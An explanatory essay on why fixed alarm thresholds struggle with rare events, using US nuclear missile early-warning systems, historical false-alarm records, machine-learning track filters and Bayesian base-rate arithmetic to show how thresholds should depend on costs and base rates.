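# Fixed alarm thresholds and rare events: why automated detectors fail, and the case of nuclear early warning

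## What is an alarm threshold, and where do nuclear warning systems use one?

An alarm threshold is a preset level at which an automated system raises an alarm or takes action. A smoke detector sounds when smoke in its chamber scatters more than a fixed amount of light. A bank's fraud software blocks a payment when its estimate of the likelihood of fraud passes a fixed figure. In each case, the system reduces data from sensors or records to a single number and compares it with a threshold that someone has chosen.

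Rules of this kind are fast, inexpensive and easy to audit, and they work well when the event is fairly common and new cases resemble old ones. They work poorly when the event almost never happens, or when the input is unlike the data the designers had. Detecting a nuclear attack involves both problems. The United States and the Soviet Union built networks of satellites and radars to detect a missile attack within minutes of launch. No large nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so the designers have no real example to learn from. Both networks have produced false alarms, and a leader who fired missiles in response to one could not call them back.

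### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input a score, which is higher when the input looks more like the event it is meant to detect. The system raises an alarm or acts when the score is above a set value, called the threshold. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the event is not happening, and a miss is an event for which the system raises no alarm.

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a minute. Quiet readings follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and readings during a real event follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3. The two curves overlap, so a reading of 2 could be a fairly high quiet reading or a fairly low reading from a real event. For any threshold *t*, quiet readings above it are false alarms and real events below it are misses. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*t*) and the miss rate is Φ(*t* − 3), where Φ(*x*) is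 the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The last column of the table gives the miss rate for a better sensor, on which real events average 4 instead of 3.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, real events average 3 | Miss rate, real events average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts false alarms by a factor of more than a hundred, but the original sensor then misses half of all real events. Moving the threshold can't lower both error rates, because it only changes how readings in the overlap are classified. Better evidence can lower both. With a threshold of 2.5, the better sensor gives about 0.6% false alarms and 6.7% misses, compared with 2.3% and 16% for the original sensor at a threshold of 2.

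These percentages are shares of readings, and a sensor that runs continuously takes many readings. At one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, even the strict threshold of 3 produces about two false alarms on a day when nothing happens.

How much such alarms matter depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among the cases or periods examined, before anyone considers the sensor evidence. The base rate cannot be worked out from the table, because the error rates would be the same whether the event happened every week or once a century. No large missile attack has happened so far, so any base rate for one has to be a judgement.

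Calibration is how closely a detector's stated confidence matches the actual frequency of events. If a detector is well calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 are real. A detector can rank inputs in the right order and still be badly calibrated. Checking its calibration directly requires a set of cases whose outcomes are known.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind not represented in the data used to build the system. The two curves are no guide to such an input because they describe only the readings used to draw them. Messmer (2025) makes this point about nuclear crises, which have left little data, arguing in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that a system trained on other material would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in one.

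### From the satellite to the president

The American warning chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

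This stage already involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the trade-off and remains one of the more detailed public accounts of the warning chain. The satellites of the time started the warning process when an infrared signal resembled the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles, but other atmospheric and ground phenomena could produce similar signals. The system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its staff with irrelevant detections, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem". The designers favoured sensitivity and accepted a steady flow of such detections.

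After the satellites, ground radars at five sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, track objects in flight. They rely on different physics from the satellites and so provide a separate check, an arrangement known as dual phenomenology. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and, according to Knight-Boyle, could detect an intercontinental missile roughly 10 minutes after launch, though the exact time depends on where it was launched.

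Tracking data also let the warning centres project where a missile will come down, and that projection can trigger an alert. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. Launches from there were not unusual. But Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser that the command centres called an emergency conference when the projected "fan" of one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the missiles, but there was no attack.

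Before a detection can reach the president, operators at the warning commands judge the data and attach a level of confidence to their report, and more senior people join in stages. In 1980 the stages were three types of telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater report how many of each type were held.

| Conference | Who takes part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
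| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Over those eighteen months the system detected 147 possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences were held, about one for every 37 possible threats. No missile attack conference had ever taken place when the senators wrote, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, know of none since. For 1977 to 1983 they give between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and zero or two threat assessment conferences. The range for missile display conferences fits the senators' count of possible threats and leaves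 out the routine calls.

At least on paper, a threshold determined when a case moved from one conference to the next. Under a White House notification table from February 1977, a threat assessment conference would progress immediately to a missile attack conference if NORAD rated its assessment "medium or high". The table is held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records. The score here was a grade that people assigned, but the rule had the same form as the line in the two-curve example.

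Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the work of Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, describe how NORAD set the confidence grade. It in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two of them justified high confidence. During a crisis the intelligence would already point towards war, so a positive indication from a single sensor system would be enough. Barrett and colleagues also write that in normal times only a high-confidence assessment would lead to a missile attack conference, which conflicts with the "medium or high" in the 1977 table. The practice may have changed between the periods the two sources cover, or one account may be simplified. Today's criteria are not public. Knight-Boyle writes only that the president would probably be told if the teams' confidence were "high enough", especially if the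 United States were already in a crisis.

Other thresholds in the chain triggered action by military forces. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers, had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, which is about as low as a threshold can be. Hart and Goldwater defended this kind of early action, arguing that crews on the ground have very few minutes to escape and that starting their engines does not send them to a target. After two false alerts that month, the command changed the instruction. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare data directly from the sensors with data from NORAD before acting.

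### How many minutes there are

Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). If the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages American weapons or the command system, detection, assessment, the conference, the decision and the launch must all happen within that time. Analysts estimate that this leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose. The *Defense Primer* (2024) repeats the estimate.

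In their model of accidental war, Barrett and colleagues assume that an American leader would have 15 to 25.5 minutes to decide whether to launch on warning of an attack by land-based missiles, most likely about 20. For submarine-launched missiles, they assume zero to 5.5 minutes, most likely a little over three. They took these values from older estimates of the time left for a "clean and informed" decision, and nobody has measured them.

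At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, to tell him that a warning system had detected a submarine missile launch off Oregon. It was a false alarm. Odom found the call "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

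Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Supporters of keeping the option argue that an enemy who could destroy the missiles or the command system first might be tempted to try. American Cold War doctrine treated the ability to retaliate as necessary to deter a Soviet attack. Some analysts outside the government reply that the pressure to decide quickly makes an accidental launch more likely. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the ground systems had added their data to the satellite report.

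The president alone can give that order, and no score or threshold governs this last step. The president has no legal duty to consult anyone, always has preplanned strike options available, and may also choose to wait until the attack lands.

### Where machine learning enters

Any claim about artificial intelligence in this chain needs to specify which step it concerns. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, lists three separate functions of the command system: detecting and characterising an attack, the conference between the president and advisers, and transmitting the president's order. Threat classification is part of the first function and involves judging what the sensors have picked up and how likely it is to be an attack, whereas a launch decision is about how to respond. As far as the recent American projects on the public record involve automation,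 they use it for threat classification.

The most concrete of them is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a new ground system for the infrared satellites. Space Operations Command (2025), then the part of the US Space Force that ran missile warning, announced that one of its squadrons had accepted the system's second delivery for operational use on 23 September 2025. The delivery included new software for processing mission data, which the command described as more accurate, faster and more automated in its connection with the sensors. The command did not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning in the announcement, so it is evidence only of more automation at the front of the chain.

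*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who assess whether a launch is a threat. It also mentions machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, made a more ambitious request in September 2026, with responses due by 24 September. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for AI-based software that would combine radar and satellite data, live video and classified intelligence reports into one current picture of space and missile threats. The software should deliver results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for three kinds of use: an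 analyst works on each alert, a person supervises and can step in, or an automated workflow takes the alert directly. The unit also wants machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command and control.

An automated workflow that receives a confidence score needs a rule for which scores to act on, and the simplest rule is a fixed threshold. Whoever sets the threshold faces the two curves again, this time without knowing their shape. The solicitation favours bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. That is understandable where real examples are scarce, but it leaves open how well synthetic attacks represent a real one.

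The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons, and Military Times reported on it in the context of conventional missile defence, where operators must allocate scarce interceptors. A connection with nuclear warning is possible, but it is an inference. No contract award appears to be public, and Agahi still described the project as a plan in mid-November 2026.

No state has publicly given an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, report that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over nuclear use, though no binding legal framework requires it. The procedures separate classification from decision, but the separation is weaker in practice because a president with less than ten minutes has little time to examine the classification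 that arrives with the warning.

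## When the alarm sounds, how likely is a real attack?

An officer looking at missile tracks on a screen needs to know how likely an attack is given the alarm, which a detector's error rates do not measure. The false-alarm rate, for example, is the chance of an alarm when there is no attack. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, which differ enormously when attacks are rare. People often treat them as interchangeable, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

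### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it is happening divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Write *A* for an attack, *E* for the evidence and P(*A* | *E*) for the probability of an attack given the evidence. Then

P(*A* | *E*) = P(*E* | *A*) × P(*A*) / P(*E*)

and, in the same way,

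P(no *A* | *E*) = P(*E* | no *A*) × P(no *A*) / P(*E*).

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(*E*), the overall probability of seeing such evidence, and leaves

P(*A* | *E*) / P(no *A* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(no *A*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | no *A*)].

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the prior odds (the first bracket on the right) times the likelihood ratio (the second bracket). The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is during an attack than without one. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

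Now assume that the chance of a large missile attack is 1% a year. This figure keeps the arithmetic easy, and the last part of this section discusses what could support a better one. Spread evenly over the year, it comes to about 1 in 36,500 on any day. Assume that a detector gives one result a day, catches 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 99.9 / 0.1, or 999. The posterior odds are 999 to 36,499, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is about 2.7%.

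Counting days gives the same answer. The assumption implies one attack in a century, or 36,500 days, and the detector will almost certainly catch it. The detector will also raise 36 or 37 false alarms, one for every 1,000 days without an attack. So about one alarm in 37 or 38 is real.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. The table keeps the detector the same and changes only the yearly chance of attack.

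| Assumed chance of attack in a year | Chance on a given day | Chance of attack after an alarm | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 3,650,000 | 0.03% | 3,650,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 365,000 | 0.27% | 365,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 36,500 | 2.7% | 36,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,650 | 21% | 3,650 |

Catching more attacks hardly changes these figures. A detector that caught every attack would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 instead of 999. Reducing false alarms makes a much larger difference. With one false alarm in 10,000 quiet days, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack rises from 2.7% to 21%. That probability reaches 50% only when false alarms are about as rare as attacks, which under the 1% assumption means one a century.

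Stefan Axelsson's paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic statement of this problem for automated alarms. It examines software that watches for break-ins on computer networks, where nearly all activity is innocent. Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in how useful such software can be, and that a low enough rate may be unachievable.

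A warning system can report high confidence in an attack even when an attack is unlikely. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) says that in October 1960 the American warning system reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Whatever that percentage measured, it was not the posterior probability of an attack.

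The reading that triggered an alarm gives more information than the alarm alone. The earlier sensor's readings average 0 when all is quiet and 3 in a real event. With a threshold of 3, its error rates give an alarm a likelihood ratio of about 370. But the likelihood ratio of a particular reading *x* is the height of the event curve at *x* divided by the height of the quiet curve, which equals e^(3*x* − 4.5). A reading of exactly 3 has a ratio of only 90, so an alarm that barely crosses the threshold is much weaker evidence than the average alarm.

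Reaching the required 36,500 takes a reading of about 5. Only 2.3% of real events produce a reading that high, so this sensor, used alone with its threshold set at even odds, would miss nearly every attack. The calculation also depends on the quiet curve being accurate far out in its tail, where it predicts a reading above 5 about once in 3.5 million days, which is too rare for anyone to check by recording quiet days.

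### From looks to years

The worked example used errors per day, but engineers often state error rates per look, that is, per reading. A sensor that takes one look every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day and about 3.15 million a year, so even a rate of one false alarm per million looks will produce about three false alarms a year. If errors on different looks are independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm is about 4%.

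Under the 1% assumption, a century would include about 315 of these false alarms and one attack, so any one alarm would have a 0.3% chance of being real. To match the detector in the worked example, which gives one false alarm per thousand quiet days, the sensor could make only one error in about 8.6 million looks.

Errors on neighbouring looks are rarely independent. Whatever causes one error may well still be there ten seconds later, so errors tend to cluster. Multiplying the error rate by the number of looks still gives the right average number of wrong looks, but there may be fewer separate alarms than that.

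In *Evidence of Absence*, an August preprint on road safety, Xu and Sankar (2026) measured the difference. They used microphones to detect vehicles hidden around the corner at a blind junction, so that a system could warn the driver before the vehicle came into view. They set the threshold by limiting the share of short time windows that could trigger wrongly in recordings with no hazard. A limit of 1% gave 58 false alarms an hour, 2% gave 107, and 5% gave 262.

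The system advances in steps of a tenth of a second, or 36,000 steps an hour, so a 1% limit allows up to 360 wrong steps an hour. The number of alarms is lower, presumably because a run of wrong steps counts as one alarm. A driver would still hear roughly one false warning a minute from a system with a stated error rate of 1%.

The exact figures are uncertain because the hazard-free recordings last only 0.103 hours, or about six minutes. One alarm in that time equals 9.7 an hour, so the figure of 58 comes from about six alarms. For the 2% limit, Xu and Sankar give a 95% interval of 19 to 214 false alarms an hour, and even 19 an hour is about one every three minutes. They suggest that designers choose a limit in alarms per hour, which a driver can judge, and calculate the rate per window from it.

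### What the Space Force's operators see

Missile-warning crews face a similar imbalance. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or over 200 a day, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023) in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article published by the service's Space Systems Command. If both figures describe the same events, about five a month are real, or 1 in 1,201 (0.08%).

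The article announced a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. A track is a series of detections that the system treats as one moving object. A team led by Anita McCorvey had won $3 million for the idea in an internal competition, out of a total budget of $5.4 million. The algorithms use logs from past operations and compare dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, altitude and motion, to classify it as real or false in real time. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real events, though a trial of that size may be too small to show how often the filter would miss one.

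If the filter passes every real track and one false track in five, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 5. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a track is real then improve from 1 to 1,200 to 1 to 240, and the share of real tracks rises from 0.08% to 0.41%. The crews' workload would be much lighter, at about 43 events a day instead of 214, but 240 of every 241 tracks that reached them would still be false.

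This calculation assumes that the filter removes the tracks it rejects. Sodders's description fits that assumption, because it has fewer false events reaching the operators. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system marks a track as probably not a missile and still shows it to the operator, who decides. That would help operators sort the tracks without reducing the number on the screen. Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. New satellites could therefore cancel part of the gain, or all of it if false tracks increased fivefold.

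It is uncertain whether the filter entered service. Sodders gave January to March 2025 as the target for operational acceptance. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected the ground stations for the infrared satellites to start using it in 2025. Neither article confirms that this happened. In 2026, Agahi mentioned the filter only as software that Northrop Grumman was developing.

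"Real" in these figures means any actual missile event, and none has ever been a nuclear attack. McCorvey referred to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza when she described the real-world events her staff support. The definition also seems to vary between sources. The Space Force's ratio implies about 65 real events a year, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* gives a figure of up to 600 real launches a year reported to the missile warning centre in the late 1980s, when General John Piotrowski commanded NORAD.

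The share of tracks that belong to a nuclear attack is far smaller than 0.08%. At 6,500 a month, the crews see 78,000 potential events a year. If the yearly chance of attack is 1% and a whole attack counts as one event, about one event in 7.8 million would be an attack. The filter would raise that to about one in 1.6 million. A large attack would produce many tracks at once, which would be much stronger evidence than any single track.

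### How many alarms there have been

The table below repeats the calculation with real alarms from the North American records. It adds up Hart and Goldwater's conference counts, given earlier, for January 1979 to June 1980. The last column uses the 1% assumption and also assumes that a real attack would certainly have led to each kind of conference.

| Event treated as the alarm | Number in 18 months | Yearly rate | Chance that one is an attack |
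|---|---|---|---|
| Any missile display conference | 3,850 | 2,567 | 0.0004% |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 | 98 | 0.01% |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | 2.7 | 0.4% |

By the time senior officers joined a call, the duty officers' screening had raised the odds that the alarm was a real attack almost a thousandfold, but the chance was still well below 1%. The period also had unusually many conferences. Barrett and colleagues list some years between 1977 and 1983 with no threat assessment conference, so averaging over more years would give a lower rate of conferences and a somewhat higher chance that each one was for a real attack.

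Other accounts of the same eighteen months differ slightly. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists five threat assessment conferences because it includes the 6 June 1980 repeat of an equipment fault. Phillips's Harvard Crimson article, *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, also lists five, but gives 148 possible threats instead of 147. Using five conferences lowers the 0.4% in the table to 0.3%.

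A larger problem is that the public record may be incomplete. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes a memorandum of 7 June 1980 from the defense secretary to President Carter that mentions another false alert that spring. The public had not known about that alert, and its details are still classified. Hart and Goldwater also found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of false messages produced by its own computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought there might be two or three such messages a year.

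The figure in circulation for 1977 to 1984 is 20,784 false indications of missile attack, more than 5% of them serious enough for a second look. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, gives the figure in a note and attributes it to the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. The total averages about 2,600 a year, close to the yearly rate of all display conferences in the Senate report. Five percent of that is about 130 a year, within the range that Barrett and colleagues give for 1977 to 1983. The numbers therefore look sound, and are probably counts of the same conferences.

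The label "false indications of missile attack" is harder to defend, because many of the 20,784 must have been real foreign launches that the crews correctly judged harmless. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* explained that the Pentagon's command centre opened a missile display conference whenever the sensors detected a missile launch. The routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater reported also included some that officers called because they were moving or reconfiguring a sensor.

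In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) criticised earlier researchers for counting every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. She counted six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. She also argued that the number of conferences could rise without the system becoming less reliable, because the United States had introduced more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

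The system produced about two false alarms a year or about 2,600, depending on the definition. The larger figure describes what duty officers dealt with, and the smaller one is closer to what might have reached a president. After the repairs of 1980, the head of the GAO, Bowsher (1985), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had addressed the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped", though he gave no count.

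### The base rate of something that has never happened

Counting past events, the usual way to estimate a base rate, works poorly for nuclear war. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) calculate that one nuclear war in the 72 years from 1945 to 2017 suggests a rate of 1 in 72, or 1.4% a year, but they reject this estimate. The Second World War began before anyone had nuclear weapons and ended when only one country had them, so it is a poor guide to a world of mutual deterrence. The danger also varies from year to year with relations between states. Several incidents might have become wars with slightly worse luck, which points to a higher rate. And if a very large nuclear war had occurred, there might be nobody left to count it, so a peaceful record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

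No large nuclear missile attack has occurred in the 65 or so years since intercontinental missiles entered service. This record makes high attack rates implausible, though it does not show that the rate is zero. If the chance of attack had been 4.5% every year, the probability of no attack so far would have been only about 5%, so a constant annual rate much above 4.5% is hard to believe. That probability is 52% with an annual rate of 1%, and 94% with a rate of 0.1%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by a likelihood ratio of just 1.8, which is weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ by a factor of ten.

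Another approach breaks the path to war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellman (2008) for a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Hellman estimated from history that events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year, and that each has a 0.33 probability of starting one. He had no data for the remaining steps, the use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, so he assigned each a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of such a war of about 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

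Most of that range comes from the two steps without data, but the other steps are also uncertain. Baum and colleagues point out that the rate of starting events is based on only three cases, and that there could easily have been one or six. The model also covers only one route to war. Baum and colleagues' own model covers 14 and draws on a list of 60 historical incidents, but they decline to estimate the total probability because doing so would involve "considerable guesswork". Specialists even disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues (2014) argued that many came quite close, while Tertrais (2017) argued that none has since 1945.

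The base rate for a warning system is also narrower than the chance of nuclear war. For American sensors, the relevant event is a large missile attack on North America. Baum and colleagues divide nuclear wars into those a state starts deliberately and those it starts in response to a false alarm. American sensors would correctly detect a Russian launch of either type, so Russian launches caused by false alarms count toward the American base rate, and the reverse is also true.

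These estimates range from 0.02% to 4.5% a year, a factor of more than 200. For the detector in the worked example, the chance that an alarm is real would be between about 0.05% and 11%. A single alarm from such a detector on an ordinary day is therefore probably false, whichever estimate is used. But a president might act very differently on a 1-in-9 chance than on a 1-in-2,000 chance, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

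The chance that an alarm is real is harder to estimate in a crisis than on an ordinary day. Suppose that during a severe crisis the chance of attack on a given day rises to 1 in 1,000. An alarm from the same detector would then mean a 50% chance of attack. But Baum and colleagues add that some kinds of false alarm become more likely when tensions are high, which would make an alarm weaker evidence. If the detector gave false alarms on 1% of such days instead of 0.1%, the 50% would fall to 9%. Officers would have only a few days of crisis data from which to judge how much the chance of attack and the false alarm rate had changed.

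## Where should the threshold be set, and can one setting stay right?

The right threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A 2.7% chance that an alarm is real is high enough to justify waking a senior officer but far too low to justify firing a missile.

### The expected-cost rule

Write *p* for the posterior probability of an attack, C(false alarm) for the cost of acting when there is no attack, and C(miss) for the cost of holding back when there is one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

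*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a false launch and a failure to respond are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false launch is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. A ratio of 10 gives 91%, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 99.9%. Nobody can measure this ratio for nuclear war, so it has to be a value judgement.

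Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can have costs too. The threshold depends on how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same circumstances. In the nuclear case, the cost of a miss is therefore only what a launch on warning would have achieved and a later response could not. It excludes the deaths caused by missiles already in flight, because a launch cannot stop those missiles. A false launch starts a war that was not happening, which is a strong reason to set its cost much higher than that of a miss.

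For other decisions the threshold can be far below 50%. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2.3%. A single threshold for all payments would be wrong for most of them, even if the bank knew each probability exactly.

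### When the base rate moves

Combining the expected-cost rule with Bayes' rule shows how strong the sensor evidence has to be. The rule is to act when

likelihood ratio > [C(false alarm) / C(miss)] × [P(no *A*) / P(*A*)].

The first bracket contains the costs and the second contains the base rate. The cost ratio stays at 100. On an ordinary day, at the earlier assumed 1 in 36,500 chance of attack, the cut is 100 × 36,499, or about 3.65 million. During a severe crisis, on a day with a 1% chance of attack, the cut is 100 × 99, or 9,900.

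| Chance of attack on the day | Likelihood ratio needed for 99% | Chance of attack at a likelihood ratio of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 36,500 | 3,650,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 99.9% |

The last column shows what would happen if officers set the threshold for the 1% day and then left it there. On an ordinary day they would act at a probability of 21%, although the relative losses justify acting only at 99%. If a failure to respond counts as a loss of 1 unit, launching at 21% has an expected loss of about 79 units, against 0.2 for holding back. Keeping the ordinary threshold during the crisis would be the opposite mistake, because officers would not act until the probability reached 99.997%.

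For the earlier sensor with two overlapping curves, the threshold is a reading of about 4.6 in a crisis and about 6.5 in ordinary times. Only 6% of real events produce a reading above 4.6, and about 0.02% produce one above 6.5, so this sensor alone could hardly ever justify a launch.

In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) tested how classifiers perform when the base rate changes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real cases caught. On a mammography dataset, when real cases became four times rarer than in training, a standard classifier had an F1 score of 0.28. A method that re-estimated the base rate and adjusted its likelihood-ratio threshold scored 0.68. The second method also averaged several models, which may account for some of the gap.

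The method estimates the base rate from the cases it receives. When the share of real cases jumped from 3% to 12%, it needed about 30 to 50 steps to catch up. A nuclear warning system has no stream of attacks to estimate from, so people would have to judge the base rate in a crisis. These tests changed only how common real cases were. When Alsulaimawi also added a lot of noise to the inputs, the method's score fell below 0.35.

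A fixed threshold on a correct posterior probability still works when the base rate changes. When a crisis begins, the same evidence gives a higher posterior, so a 99% threshold can stay where it is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that, for a calibrated model, the best threshold depends only on how harmful false alarms and missed events are. The paper assumes that the base rate is the same in training and in use. If the base rate changes, a fixed threshold will no longer be right for a raw score or for a probability calculated with the old base rate.

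Elkan gives a formula for correcting such a probability. A figure of 99% that was right for a day with a 1% base rate becomes 21% on an ordinary day, provided that attacks and quiet days each produce the same kinds of sensor readings as before. The correction can be very large for software trained on simulated attacks. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust a 50% threshold when a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes is used on a different mix. By the same reasoning, if software were trained on half simulated attacks and half quiet data, a score of 99.997% on an ordinary day would mean that an attack was as likely as not. The 99% threshold would correspond to a score of about 99.99997%.

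If the posterior is correct and the losses from each kind of error are stable, no other rule using the same evidence has a lower expected loss than a properly set fixed threshold. Ramirez is therefore mistaken about such cases when he writes, in the opinion article *The Petrov guardrail*, that an algorithm "calculates probability and acts on a pre-defined threshold", and treats this rigidity as a danger to nuclear stability. His objection has more force against a system whose score has an old base rate built into it, or one for which the losses change while it runs. Whether any detector's score is a correct posterior is a separate question.

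### Tuning on a record with no attacks

Designers often choose a threshold by trying several on past data and keeping the one that performs best. Which one performs best depends on the measure of performance. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) classifies common measures by how they weigh false alarms against missed events and what mix of cases they assume.

Accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, is the simplest measure. With one attack in 36,500 days, a system that never raises an alarm is right on 99.997% of days, while the detector in the earlier worked example is right on 99.9%. Over a century the silent system makes one mistake and the detector makes 36 or 37, so a designer who went by accuracy would choose the silent system.

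Flores and colleagues show that maximising accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, where more than half the papers used it. Elkan describes the same problem in C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often produces a tree that assigns every case to the common class. Elkan calls such a classifier "useless" when missing a rare case has serious consequences.

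A weighted loss corrects this by counting some errors more heavily than others. If a miss counts as *W* false alarms, the silent system's loss over the century is *W* and the detector's is about 36.5, so the detector is better once *W* is above about 37. Weighting misses more heavily would be reasonable for an alarm that wakes an officer. For a launch, where a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, never acting gives a loss of 1 over the century and acting on every alarm from this detector gives about 3,650, so never launching on warning is far better.

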